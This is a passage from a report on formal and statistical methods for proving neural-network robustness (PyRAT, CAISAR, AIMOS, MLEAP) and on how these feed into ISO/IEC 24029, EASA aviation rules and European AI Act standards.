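PyRAT did much better on some larger industrial pictures. In Confiance.ai it worked with colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers each, a size that Lemesle and colleagues say industry can consider small. The team had to adapt PyRAT to run on graphics processors and use less memory. They also had to train the networks differently, with a technique from Martin Vechev's group in Zurich that bounds the outputs around each training example and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. The resulting networks were 95% accurate, and PyRAT proved them locally robust to small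 changes on more than 90% of the test set. Lemesle and colleagues don't give the size of the changes, so it is hard to judge how much protection this offers. Proving robustness on large images seems to require training the network to be provable, which a company can't do with a network it has bought.

PyRAT can round every operation pessimistically so that its bounds hold despite the computer's rounding errors, but only on ordinary processors, not on graphics processors. If the proofs on large images ran on graphics processors, as the changes suggest, they lack protection against rounding errors, as the 2017 Reluplex proofs did.

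PyRAT has since gained support for transformers, but it remains closed source under a CEA licence, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

### CAISAR: one property, several provers

No single prover is best at everything. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *CAISAR*, counted more than 20 verification tools that researchers had produced, upgraded or abandoned in less than five years. Each has its own input format, and a property written for one tool may need rewriting for another. CAISAR is CEA-List's open-source platform for hiding these differences. It works like this:

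1. The user writes the property once in WhyML, a language that engineers already used to verify ordinary programs.
2. CAISAR translates it for each chosen tool. Some tools, such as Stanford's Marabou, work best by searching for a violation, so CAISAR turns "every input in the domain gives a correct output" into "find an input in the domain that gives an incorrect output".
3. It runs the tools on the same task.
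4. It reports which tools succeeded and which failed.

CAISAR's library includes local robustness as a ready-made property. Girard-Satabin and colleagues apply it to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, with a distance of 0.5. Their example precisely states a requirement for all inputs, but that requirement is impossible to satisfy near the boundary between two answers, so the user has to restrict it to a set of examples.

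CAISAR also lets users specify a requirement for a chain of models, such as a neural network whose output feeds a support vector machine. This matters to industry, where a learned component rarely works alone.

*Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods* (Chihani, 2023) shows that by November 2023 CAISAR could call PyRAT, Marabou and two other provers for neural networks, as well as tools for other kinds of model. Zakaria Chihani, a CEA researcher, presented this at a meeting of a different French research programme. Of the three tools, CAISAR has the weakest link to Confiance.ai. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention the Grand Défi as one of several initiatives that show the need for such work, but don't credit it with funding. The documented connection is that a founding member of Confiance.ai built the platform while the programme was running.

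### AIMOS: testing how answers should change

AIMOS (AI Metamorphism Observing Software) is a testing tool that CEA-List developed under Confiance.ai, according to CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*. It uses metamorphic testing, which requires the tester to know how the answer should change when the input changes, but not the right answer for each test.

In ACAS Xu, if an aircraft approaching from the left requires a right turn, its mirror image approaching from the right should require a left turn. AIMOS mirrors an encounter, works out the mirrored advisory and compares it with the network's output. For images, the expected output may stay the same, because a blurred photograph of a good weld still shows a good weld.

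Airbus provided the 45 ACAS Xu networks for a test of stability under mirroring. CEA-List reports that 42 were more than 95% stable, while the other three were 60% to 70% stable. Girard-Satabin and colleagues had earlier reported that the networks used after a "clear of conflict" advisory agreed with the expected answer 89.7% of the time on average, compared with 99.8% for those used after a "strong right" advisory.

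A prover checking whether a network treats mirrored encounters alike would return "no" after a single mismatch. AIMOS reports how often the network passes, so engineers can find the three weak networks and retrain them first. But engineers can infer little about the worst encounter from 95% agreement on a set of tests, and AIMOS's results are not proofs, although CEA-List describes it as software that "leverages formal methods".

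### Renault's welds

Renault's weld inspection shows how the programme combined these kinds of evidence. Cameras on the production line photograph each weld, and a neural network classifies it as normal or defective. According to *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the aim is to reduce the number of welds an operator has to inspect. The welds are on the chassis, so a missed defect can affect the car's safety.

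The network already classified welds very well, but the factory's quality managers would not rely on it. Braunschweig and colleagues describe the programme's first-year efforts to persuade them.

The engineers first degraded the photographs in ways that a factory camera might, with changed lighting, loss of focus, motion blur, and dead pixels and pixel columns. They increased each disturbance gradually and measured how the network's error changed. This is the statistical assessment of Part 1. Only Renault could tell them which disturbances occur in the factory, how strong they get, and what error the quality requirement allows.

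They then used explanation methods, some of them from Xplique, a library that DEEL had developed with ANITI, to highlight the parts of the photograph that most influenced the decision. The highlights showed that the network concentrated on one part of the weld. If an expert agrees that this is the right place to look, the network is more credible. This is close to what Part 2 calls a relevance property. However, the programme tested about a dozen explanation methods and found that none fully solved the problem.

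AIMOS later ranked several candidate networks by their stability on photographs of rear-axle welds with varying focus and exposure. Renault planned to build AIMOS into its quality control. CEA-List's *PyRAT wins formal verification competition* also lists robustness assessment of weld images at Renault among the applications of its prover, PyRAT. PyRAT proved local robustness on 224-pixel pictures that may have shown welds, but Lemesle and colleagues don't name the use case.

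### Where proof gave way to testing

| Task | Main evidence | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu (Airbus) | Proof with PyRAT, metamorphic tests with AIMOS | Networks used only where PyRAT has verified them; 42 of 45 networks over 95% stable |
| Image classifiers of 224 × 224 pixels | Proof of local robustness | Over 90% of test pictures |
| Weld inspection (Renault) | Noise tests, explanations, metamorphic tests | Networks ranked by stability |
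| Bottle counting (Air Liquide) | Measured performance | Precision above 98% |
| Objects in aerial images (Thales) | Checks on the algorithm and data, trust scores | No figures published |

The CEA and Airbus worked together on the ACAS Xu proofs with PyRAT. The proofs covered networks that Airbus had converted to 8-bit whole numbers for use on board. Computers multiply whole numbers exactly, so only the remaining steps introduce rounding errors, and PyRAT bounded those too. This result comes closest of any in the table to meeting the requirements in the supplement on formal methods for aircraft software.

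In the Air Liquide case, the company's engineers removed raindrops and snowflakes from images and turned night scenes into day scenes before passing them to the network, which they did not retrain. This approach did not involve proof. It made the system as a whole more robust but not the network itself, so whether it counts as robustness depends on which of the two is being assessed.

The programme could prove that a neural network met a functional requirement when the inputs were few and had a physical meaning. For images, it could prove at most that small changes do not alter the network's decision. The companies were more worried about rain, focus and lighting, which still had to be assessed with tests and statistics.

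### What reached the standards

Confiance.ai began too late to be the origin of the ISO/IEC 24029 series:

| Date | Confiance.ai | ISO/IEC 24029 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Not yet operational | Work on Part 2 begins |
| January 2021 | Becomes operational | |
| March 2021 | | Part 1 published |
| By October 2021 | Numalis, the editor's company, has joined | |
| July–October 2022 | | Main vote on Part 2 |
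| August 2023 | | Part 2 published |
| March 2024 | Opens its method and tools to the public | |

The programme could therefore only have influenced the structure of Part 2 between January 2021 and July 2022, when SC 42 sent out a draft that already had the final set of main clauses. The most likely channel was Numalis. CEA-List announced in October 2021 that the company had joined the programme, alongside ONERA and LNE, the French national testing laboratory. The head of Numalis was editing Part 2 while engineers at Airbus, Renault and Thales were trying out robustness tools in the same programme. They could have told him what industry needed, or commented on the draft through AFNOR. This is plausible, but there is no public record of a comment or a passage that came from Confiance.ai.

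Citations also show little contact. Lemesle and colleagues give 65 references for PyRAT and Girard-Satabin and colleagues give 38 for CAISAR, and neither list includes the ISO/IEC series. Braunschweig and colleagues cite SC 42's technical report on trustworthiness, among other sources, when describing the confused terminology that the programme's taxonomy had to sort out. Here the documented influence runs from the international committee to the French programme.

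CEA-List called Confiance.ai an active participant in recommending standards for the risks in the AI Act, but did not name a standard or a committee. It also said that the programme supplied taxonomies, methods and tools for applying the law. In 2022, Confiance.ai signed an agreement with the German technical association VDE to prepare a French-German label for responsible AI, which would have been a route to certification outside ISO.

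Confiance.ai's best documented contribution to standardisation is indirect. It gave French engineers experience applying robustness methods to real products, and it created an organisation that made standards part of its work.

### The European Trustworthy AI Association

The European Trustworthy AI Association is a non-profit body founded in Brussels in September 2025. Six of the 13 founders of Confiance.ai (Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) led a year of preparation for it, with support from the French state. The CEA, which built PyRAT, CAISAR and AIMOS, was not among the six.

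The European Trustworthy AI Association took over more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 engineering tools from the programme, according to its *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). It publishes them under open-source licences, which is incompatible with PyRAT's closed licence. By November 2025 it had made about 30 software releases, and more than 30 organisations had joined, including research laboratories in Germany, Norway, the Netherlands, Greece, Canada and the United Kingdom. The members share the cost of maintaining the tools.

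One of its first activities was an open competition on weld inspection, with data from a large European carmaker. The carmaker chose the measures of trust and weighted them to produce one score. Over a few months and more than a thousand submissions, the best score rose from 30 to 85. Because the score depends on the carmaker's weighting, the rise shows progress on that company's requirements, not robustness in general.

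The European Trustworthy AI Association also has a working group that maps AI standards and organises contributions to them, notably at ISO and CEN-CENELEC. This gave Confiance.ai's results a formal route to the committees, a year after the programme ended and two years after ISO published Part 2. For 2026 the association planned to recruit more members across Europe, add their tools, and continue contributing to standards.

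## European aviation rules for machine learning

While SC 42 was writing a robustness standard for every industry, the aviation industry and its regulator were working on their own rules for machine learning. Airbus and Thales took part in both DEEL and Confiance.ai, but they also needed approval for their products, which they could not get from a general ISO document. Industry groups are writing a technical standard for aviation, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is writing the regulation and decides whether a product complies.

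### The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

In 2019 EUROCAE and the American engineering standards body SAE International set up a joint committee on AI, which EUROCAE calls WG-114 and SAE calls G-34. Its members come from companies, universities and aviation authorities, including EASA. French companies have a strong position in it. EUROCAE lists Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as its chairs, and an engineer from the American company Collins Aerospace as its secretary.

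The group began with a statement of concerns, ER-022, which SAE publishes as AIR6988. SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) date it to April 2021, a month after DEEL's white paper, although EUROCAE's website gives December 2020. According to the abstract of SAE International's *SAE AIR6988*, the group reviewed existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems and assessed whether they suit a typical machine learning process. It then set out what a new standard would need in order to cover both aircraft and ground systems.

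That new standard is ED-324, which SAE numbers ARP6983. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes an interim version, which covers engineering from the whole system down to individual hardware and software items. It adds a level between these for the "ML constituent", roughly the trained model and what surrounds it.

Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V. They go down one side from requirements to code, and up the other side testing each step. ED-324 turns this into a W. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for neural networks, the first V covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the target hardware. For a neural network the work goes roughly like this:

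1. Derive the network's requirements from those of the aircraft system.
2. Collect, label and check the data.
3. Train the network and verify the trained model.
4. Convert it into the version that will run on board, called the inference model.
5. Verify the inference model on the real hardware and integrate it into the system.

The exact requirements for robustness and formal methods in the ED-324 drafts are not public, because EUROCAE gave the drafts only to registered reviewers. The standard builds on DO-178C, whose supplement on formal methods already allows certification credit for proofs about code. That should help a company that wants to prove that the on-board software computes what the trained model computed. Proofs about the learned behaviour itself are a separate question, and the best public guide to them is EASA's guidance, since companies want to use ED-324 to satisfy EASA.

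The group finalised Draft 7 in 2025, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September. The expected publication date moved from the second quarter of 2025 to December 2025 and then to June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now appears to give December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (June 2026) still lists ED-324 among the standards under development. The group plans a supporting document and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for mid-2027.

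### Stability and robustness in EASA's guidance

EASA published an AI roadmap in February 2020 and a concept paper for machine learning in December 2021. The first version of the concept paper covered Level 1, AI that assists people. Issue 2, from March 2024, added Level 2, in which people and AI systems work as a team. In June 2026 EASA released a new version for consultation, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* quotes EASA as saying that at Level 3 the human user may be remote or "not present during the operation".

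EASA treats stability and robustness as separate concepts. The fullest comparison with ISO/IEC is in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project. In its executive summary, *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues explain that in Issue 2 stability concerns regular inputs and robustness concerns adverse ones. ISO/IEC tends to put both under robustness. For a camera used to detect runways, EASA would treat slight sensor noise on a clear day as a question of stability and low sun glaring off a wet runway as one of robustness.

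EASA also asks about more stages than ISO/IEC does:

| Stage | EASA's objective | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training algorithm | LM-11 | Compare models trained on different versions of the data |
| Trained model | LM-12 and LM-13 | Tests against requirements, with disturbed inputs and edge cases |
| Conversion to on-board form | IMP-04 | Verify that the model's properties survive |
| Inference model | IMP-08 | Monitor the domain and look for outliers and novel inputs |
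| Whole system | | Monitor performance and have a fallback |

LM-11 has no equivalent in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Galibert and colleagues propose a formal version, in which two networks must differ in performance by less than ε if their training sets share more than N examples. For example, if a developer replaces 500 of 10,000 training pictures and retrains, and accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.6%, the algorithm passes with an ε of 0.5 percentage points but fails with an ε of 0.3. A network could satisfy every stability criterion in Part 2 of the series even if its training process would have produced a much worse network from slightly different data.

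In a project with Collins Aerospace that reported in April 2023, EASA had already studied formal methods, which can prove properties of a network. Engineers applied them to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the consequences of an error are less immediate than in flight control. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the concept paper's key objectives.

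### The MLEAP project

MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) ran from May 2022 to May 2024 to find concrete ways of meeting the concept paper's objectives. The EU funded it through its Horizon Europe research programme, and the European Commission delegated the project's management to EASA. The budget was €1,457,400, according to EASA's project flyer, *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*.

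Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis carried out the work. Airbus Protect is an Airbus subsidiary formerly called Apsys, whose engineers had helped to write DEEL's white paper. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, supplied the technical lead, Olivier Galibert. According to Numalis' *MLEAP project*, Arnault Ioualalen, the editor of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, led the Numalis team. He is also an author of the final report. The report carries a disclaimer that it expresses the contractors' opinions and does not bind EASA.

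The team worked on data quality, on generalisation (how well a network performs on data it has not seen) and on robustness. It had three aviation use cases:

| Use case | Input | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | Audio, with accents including French and Chinese | At most 10% of words wrong |
| Finding damage on aircraft, such as dents and lightning strikes | Photographs | 95% accuracy |
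| ACAS Xu collision avoidance for drones | A few numbers | Reproduce the lookup tables completely |

An accuracy target like 95% doesn't settle whether a system is safe. Galibert and colleagues point out that developers also need to know how the remaining 5%, the errors, are distributed and whether the rest of the system can handle them. If a system gets one word in ten wrong, an error in an altitude matters much more than an error in a greeting.

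### Testing, proving and judging robustness

The MLEAP team used the same three groups of methods as Part 1. One statistical method is to add increasing amounts of noise to the inputs, as Confiance.ai's engineers did with Renault's weld photographs. Once the noise makes performance inadequate, an expert looks at the noisy examples and decides whether they could still occur in service.

The formal experiments included abstract interpretation of image networks. The team checked whether a convolutional network's decisions withstood simulated radiation and halo effects, and analysed the boxes that the widely used object detector YOLOv5 draws around objects. It also ran nnenum, an automatic verifier, on a set of defined properties. In the executive summary, the team concludes that EASA's stability and robustness requirements are workable in practice but doesn't give the share of properties it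 proved.

Before the experiments, the authors rated how well each group of methods suits each task:

| Task | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of the training algorithm | Suitable | Not suitable, algorithm probably too large | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Exploring corner cases | Suitable | Possible, combined with statistics | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios |
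| Relevance | Not suitable | Suitable, combined with expert assessment | Expert judgement |
| Reachability | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Scaling up | By sampling | "Doable but locally" | Needs human work |

Formal methods can be applied to large neural networks, but only to verify local properties. Global proofs are currently possible only for some networks with few inputs. Few tools scale to large networks, and most of the best ones use abstract interpretation.

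Galibert and colleagues note that researchers have not properly defined local robustness for natural language, so most verification tools don't easily handle language models. A word such as "left" can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. This matters for air traffic control, where the team's best candidates for speech transcription were transformers.

The work on generalisation ran into size as well, with a different kind of mathematics. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The simplest textbook bound adds √(k/2n) to the training error, where n is the number of training examples and k grows with the number of different networks that training could have produced. With 32-bit parameters, k is about 22 per parameter. For a million training examples this gives:

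| Parameters | Largest possible rise in the error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | About 10.5 percentage points |
| 10 million | About 1,050 percentage points |

The second bound contains no information, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Galibert and colleagues tested several bounds and found that they could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep ones. They recommend combining methods, which is also Part 1's advice.

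### What the MLEAP report takes from ISO/IEC 24029

MLEAP is the clearest documented link between aviation research and the ISO/IEC 24029 series. The report identifies Numalis as the series' editor and describes the standards as a way to spread good practice in using formal methods. Beyond that, Galibert and colleagues use the series in four ways:

- They take their general procedure for assessing robustness, in six steps, from Part 1.
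- They introduce the formal methods with the descriptions in Parts 1 and 2.
- They set out stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability as ISO/IEC defines them, and add a mathematical formula for each. The one for stability is the usual definition of local robustness.
- They compare these concepts with EASA's and judge that the two overlap without being fully aligned, but do not contradict each other.

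They also criticise the series for giving little detail in Part 1 on how to obtain test data, which can be a severe problem in some industries. To predict a failure, for example, a network needs examples of it, but safety systems may have prevented it from ever happening. ISO/IEC also leaves out the architecture around the network.

The four uses show that ISO/IEC 24029 influenced MLEAP, but it is less certain that MLEAP influenced EASA's own texts. EASA reports that preliminary MLEAP results enriched Issue 2 of its concept paper but does not specify which ones. Relevance would be the easiest concept to trace, but Galibert and colleagues wrote in May 2024, after Issue 2 had come out, that EASA's paper did not contain it. They suggested that relevance could expand EASA's notion of robustness. EASA's paper instead had explainability, which EASA requires for all applications, not only for tasks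 that humans can do.

The report's treatment of relevance is further evidence that Numalis had a particular interest in the subject. The report rates abstract interpretation highest among formal methods for proving relevance, rates optimisation lower and gives solvers no mark. It explains this rating by the "abstract gradient", a then unpublished technique that Numalis developed with the European Space Agency in 2021 and 2022, while SC 42 was drafting Part 2. The first tool in the report's survey is Saimple, which it credits with verifying relevance. Numalis was thus rating its own method in a report for a regulator, and readers had no published work against which to check the rating.

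MLEAP cannot have had much effect on Part 2 in return, because the project began only two months before the main vote on the draft. But EASA and the consortium presented the project's interim results on 30 June 2023 to WG-114/G-34, the group drafting the aviation standard. EASA intends to use the findings in its work in that group and in its rulemaking.

### Rules since 2025

In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, and covers systems that learn from data. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, names Issue 2 of the concept paper as the basis. Any effect MLEAP had on Issue 2 could therefore carry over into the regulation.

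EASA is responding to the AI Act, but the Act applies to aircraft indirectly. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), civil aviation is among the products for which the EU introduces AI requirements through sector law. Aircraft makers will therefore look mainly to EASA's rules.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

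### How the aviation texts differ from ISO/IEC 24029

| | Aviation texts | ISO/IEC 24029 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding force | EASA's rules will be law; ED-324 will probably be a recognised way to comply | Voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding |
| Scope | A particular system, including its data, training and hardware | Any neural network in any industry |
| Who must be satisfied | EASA | Whoever asks for the assessment |

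ED-324 will not be law, but industry standards can become nearly compulsory in aviation. Delseny and colleagues show how this works for large aeroplanes, where EASA's certification specifications lead to DO-178C for software. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* predicts that ED-324 will gain similar recognition, so that a company that applies it will comply with EASA's coming framework. A company that preferred its own method would probably have to persuade EASA that it was just as good. No regulator gives ISO/IEC 24029 this kind of backing.

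Research on certification often starts with a single modest case. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) covers only convolutional networks that engineers train during development and never retrain in flight. ED-324 is to cover aeronautical products in general, but a company still has to apply it to one system with one intended function.

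The development process that MLEAP recommends supplies the numbers that Part 2 leaves open. The network's requirements come from those of the whole system, and its error must stay within what the system can tolerate. A developer whose sensors are off by 0.1 would have to start from that figure rather than a more convenient one.

Customers can decide for themselves whether to accept an ISO/IEC 24029 assessment, but in aviation the developer has to convince EASA. The agency has started looking at products before the final rules are in place. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme and supervised the robustness part of MLEAP, has said that the agency was working on several AI certification projects. One was a system that detects other aircraft, which EASA might certify in early 2026, with continuous safety assessment once it was in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation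 on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

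## AFNOR's mandate, European standards and the turn to statistical methods, 2021–2026

Aviation has its own rules for machine learning, but many other industries will depend on the standards behind the EU AI Act. Under the Grand Défi that also funded Confiance.ai, the French government paid AFNOR to prepare for these standards. AFNOR's job was to create standards to accompany the certification of critical AI-based systems.

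ActuIA puts the state's commitment at €1.2 million, less than 3% of Confiance.ai's €45 million budget. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because a standards body mainly organises meetings, and the experts' employers often pay for their time.

AFNOR consulted 260 participants from the French AI sector in summer 2021 and then published a roadmap with six axes:

1. standards on trust
2. standards on governance and management, including quality and risk
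3. standards on human oversight and incident reporting
4. standards on the competence of certification bodies
5. standards for digital tools such as simulation
6. easier access to standards

Robustness is one of six priority characteristics under the axis on trust, alongside security, safety, explainability, transparency and fairness. AFNOR wanted each characteristic to have a definition, technical requirements, metrics and controls.

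*Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, a report by the French AI association Hub France IA on a joint project with AFNOR, dates the roadmap to March 2021. That can't be right, because AFNOR based the roadmap on a consultation it held that summer. Early 2022 fits much better, and the report may be off by a year.

The roadmap therefore came too late to have prompted Part 1 or Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series. At most, it could have encouraged French experts to comment on Part 2 before the main vote.

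One purpose of the mandate was to increase France's influence over standards and promote those that serve its interests. Hub France IA credits France with influencing two European projects, one on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and one on a catalogue of AI risks, but does not mention ISO/IEC 24029.

### How little many firms knew about standards

AFNOR and Hub France IA began a 16-month project in October 2022 to interest French companies in AI standards. Two introductory conferences in summer 2022 had drawn 112 attendances. Nine online sessions between October 2022 and April 2023 drew another 251, with 10 to 46 at each. These totals probably count some people more than once.

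The report rates how mature the participants were on each subject. It judges the knowledge of organisations that use AI systems to be insufficient on regulation and nil on standards. The organisers explain that few organisations had used AI for long, and that nobody expects users, who come at the end of the chain, to know the standards for designing a system. Companies that supply AI knew more but worried about the price of standards and the cost of applying them, which they thought small firms could hardly bear.

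The sessions covered risk, ethics, compliance, the legal framework and the environmental impact of AI, but none was about robustness. Participants recommended clear criteria for trust, with an emphasis on data quality, bias, explainability and transparency. They were not a representative sample, but their requests suggest that most French firms were not asking for a standard on proving robustness. Demand for one came from the makers of aircraft, cars and similar products, and from the few companies and laboratories that build verification tools.

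### How the series entered Europe

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the requested subjects, along with accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Companies that follow the resulting harmonised standards can be presumed to comply with the law. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the standards were due by April 2025, and the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026.

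CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series in 2023. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls it the only international standard on robustness that the EU has adopted so far, but wrongly describes it as a harmonised standard. Part 1 is a technical report without requirements, so it cannot give a presumption of conformity.

Part 2 does contain requirements, and European experts considered adopting it. In its notice on the proposal, BSI justified it by arguing that robustness is important for building a "trustworthiness framework" for AI systems. The entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* in Genorma's standards database shows that a review of the proposal closed on 10 January 2023, and still lists the European version as in development. Tamponi and colleagues did not count it among the adopted standards in 2025. The proposal therefore seems to have stalled.

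Part 2 alone could not have met the Commission's request. It sets no minimum level of robustness, and it covers only neural networks, whereas the AI Act also applies to other kinds of AI.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 then chose not to develop its main standards, on trustworthiness and risk management, jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the specific European context. By contrast, SC 42 had prepared Part 2 in collaboration with JTC 21.

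On 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed registering any new project not directly linked to the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. Anyone who wanted to revive the European adoption of Part 2 or propose Part 3 would probably have had to show such a link or wait.

### The European standard on robustness

JTC 21 is answering the request on robustness with its AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* explains that the framework covers five of the Commission's subjects: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. On the same undated page, the organisers say they are "urgently looking for experts" in accuracy and robustness, which suggests that this part of the work was short of people.

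The structure has changed since. In May 2025 DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2. JTC 21 has since given Part 2 to transparency, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows, although one DIN page still carries the old title above the new description. Accuracy and robustness now have a part each:

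| Part | Subject | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Logging | Draft sent out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |
| 2 | Transparency | DIN lists a draft edition dated January 2027 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026, according to DIN |
| 5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026, according to DIN |

Human oversight is presumably Part 3. The drafters of Part 5 can reuse whatever they had written for the old Part 2. But no draft of Part 5 is public, so nobody outside the committee can yet say what it will require or whether it will cite ISO/IEC 24029.

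iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging, makes other standards part of its requirements, including ISO/IEC 24970, which began as an SC 42 text on logging. JTC 21's method would therefore allow Part 5 to cite ISO/IEC 24029 in the same way. The logging draft also ties its requirements to the possible harm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, for example, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A robustness standard built like this would require more evidence where errors do more damage, but might let the provider choose between proof and testing.

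The AI Act's split between robustness and cybersecurity could also reduce the role of formal methods in Part 5. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples. Most proofs about image networks concern small input changes of this kind, so a provider may use them as evidence of cybersecurity rather than robustness.

### Who drafts it

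Working Group 4 of JTC 21, on foundational and societal aspects, is responsible for the framework, and French experts hold prominent positions in it. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* names three convenors for the part on accuracy: Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai from France and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug from Germany. Panai was also a contact for the urgent call for robustness experts. For the part on transparency, StandICT lists Bezombes and an Italian expert, Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi. StandICT lists only experts it funds, so the lists omit the rest of the working group, and there is no list for Part 5.

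Bezombes chaired AFNOR's AI committee when it published the roadmap. In his StandICT.eu profile, he says his work supports robustness, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and transparency. He also obtained support for a project on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. He expects assessors to judge robustness and similar characteristics "for defined domains and operating conditions".

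Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series also makes the domain the starting point of any robustness claim. But operational domains are a common idea in the car industry, so Bezombes may not have taken the idea from Part 2. AFNOR's mandate is a more direct link. Its aim was to increase French influence on trust standards, and the chair of AFNOR's committee went on to convene European work on them. France had influence over who leads the drafting, but it isn't clear how much this affected the text on robustness.

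### A race with the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, before most of the standards were ready. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. Like ISO, they normally hold a second, formal vote after the enquiry. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. The drafters then deal with the comments after publication, in the next version of the standard.

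The logging draft's planned publication is about a year after its enquiry. At that pace, the robustness standard would have to go out for enquiry around the end of 2026 to appear before the first of the new deadlines. The quality management standard moved faster. CEN-CENELEC announced its enquiry for the weeks after 23 October 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, less than nine months later. At that pace, the drafters of Part 5 would have until about March 2027 to send it out for enquiry. The Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal before companies could rely on the presumption of conformity.

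According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC call it exceptional and temporary, and point out that the enquiry remains open to all national members. For robustness, the procedure would give a small drafting group more power. If countries approve a draft with a weak or confusing requirement, it can remain in force until the next edition.

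Robustness standards are behind those on other subjects. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, already lists a published standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists among the major JTC 21 standards.

### Spain's interim guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to robustness for companies to use in the meantime. The guide names the old Part 2 of the European framework as the future foundational standard. JTC 21 has rearranged the parts, so companies that look up Part 2 will find a standard on transparency.

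The guide's account of robustness closely resembles the ISO/IEC formal methods standard. AESIA describes stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, suggests a vote to settle disputes about relevance, and gives the example of a car that a network must still recognise after a 5-degree rotation. This overlap is too specific to be a coincidence, and is the clearest sign that the series has affected how European authorities explain the AI Act, even though JTC 21 hasn't adopted Part 2.

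AESIA extends these properties to other kinds of AI, such as decision trees, and checks them by testing. One of its examples is a system that detects false reports:

1. Select equal numbers of reports labelled true and false.
2. Make new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of its words.
3. Measure how much the system's output varies between a report and its new versions.

In this example the sensitivity property comes from the vocabulary of formal methods, but the evidence is statistical.

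### Part 3: statistics for wide exploration

SC 42 is writing its own standard for this kind of evidence. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 24029-3* shows that the committee registered the project on 22 August 2023, the month in which ISO published Part 2. ISO/IEC registered the draft international standard on 2 December 2025, and voting had closed by 28 April 2026. The ISO/IEC page still lists the draft as under development, so Part 3 does not appear to have been published yet.

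The draft's introduction gives the two standards different roles. Formal methods can show that a system maintains its performance under "locally varying conditions", while statistical methods can explore those conditions more widely. By 2025 ISO/IEC was thus presenting proof as a tool for the neighbourhood of an input, a much smaller role than in the 2020 proposal for Part 2, which called for formal methods to cover whole domains.

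ISO/IEC distinguishes two kinds of robustness by comparing the conditions with the domain for which the developer designed the network:

- In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the domain. For a system that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, these include people talking in the background, a cheap microphone, or English technical terms that have become part of German.
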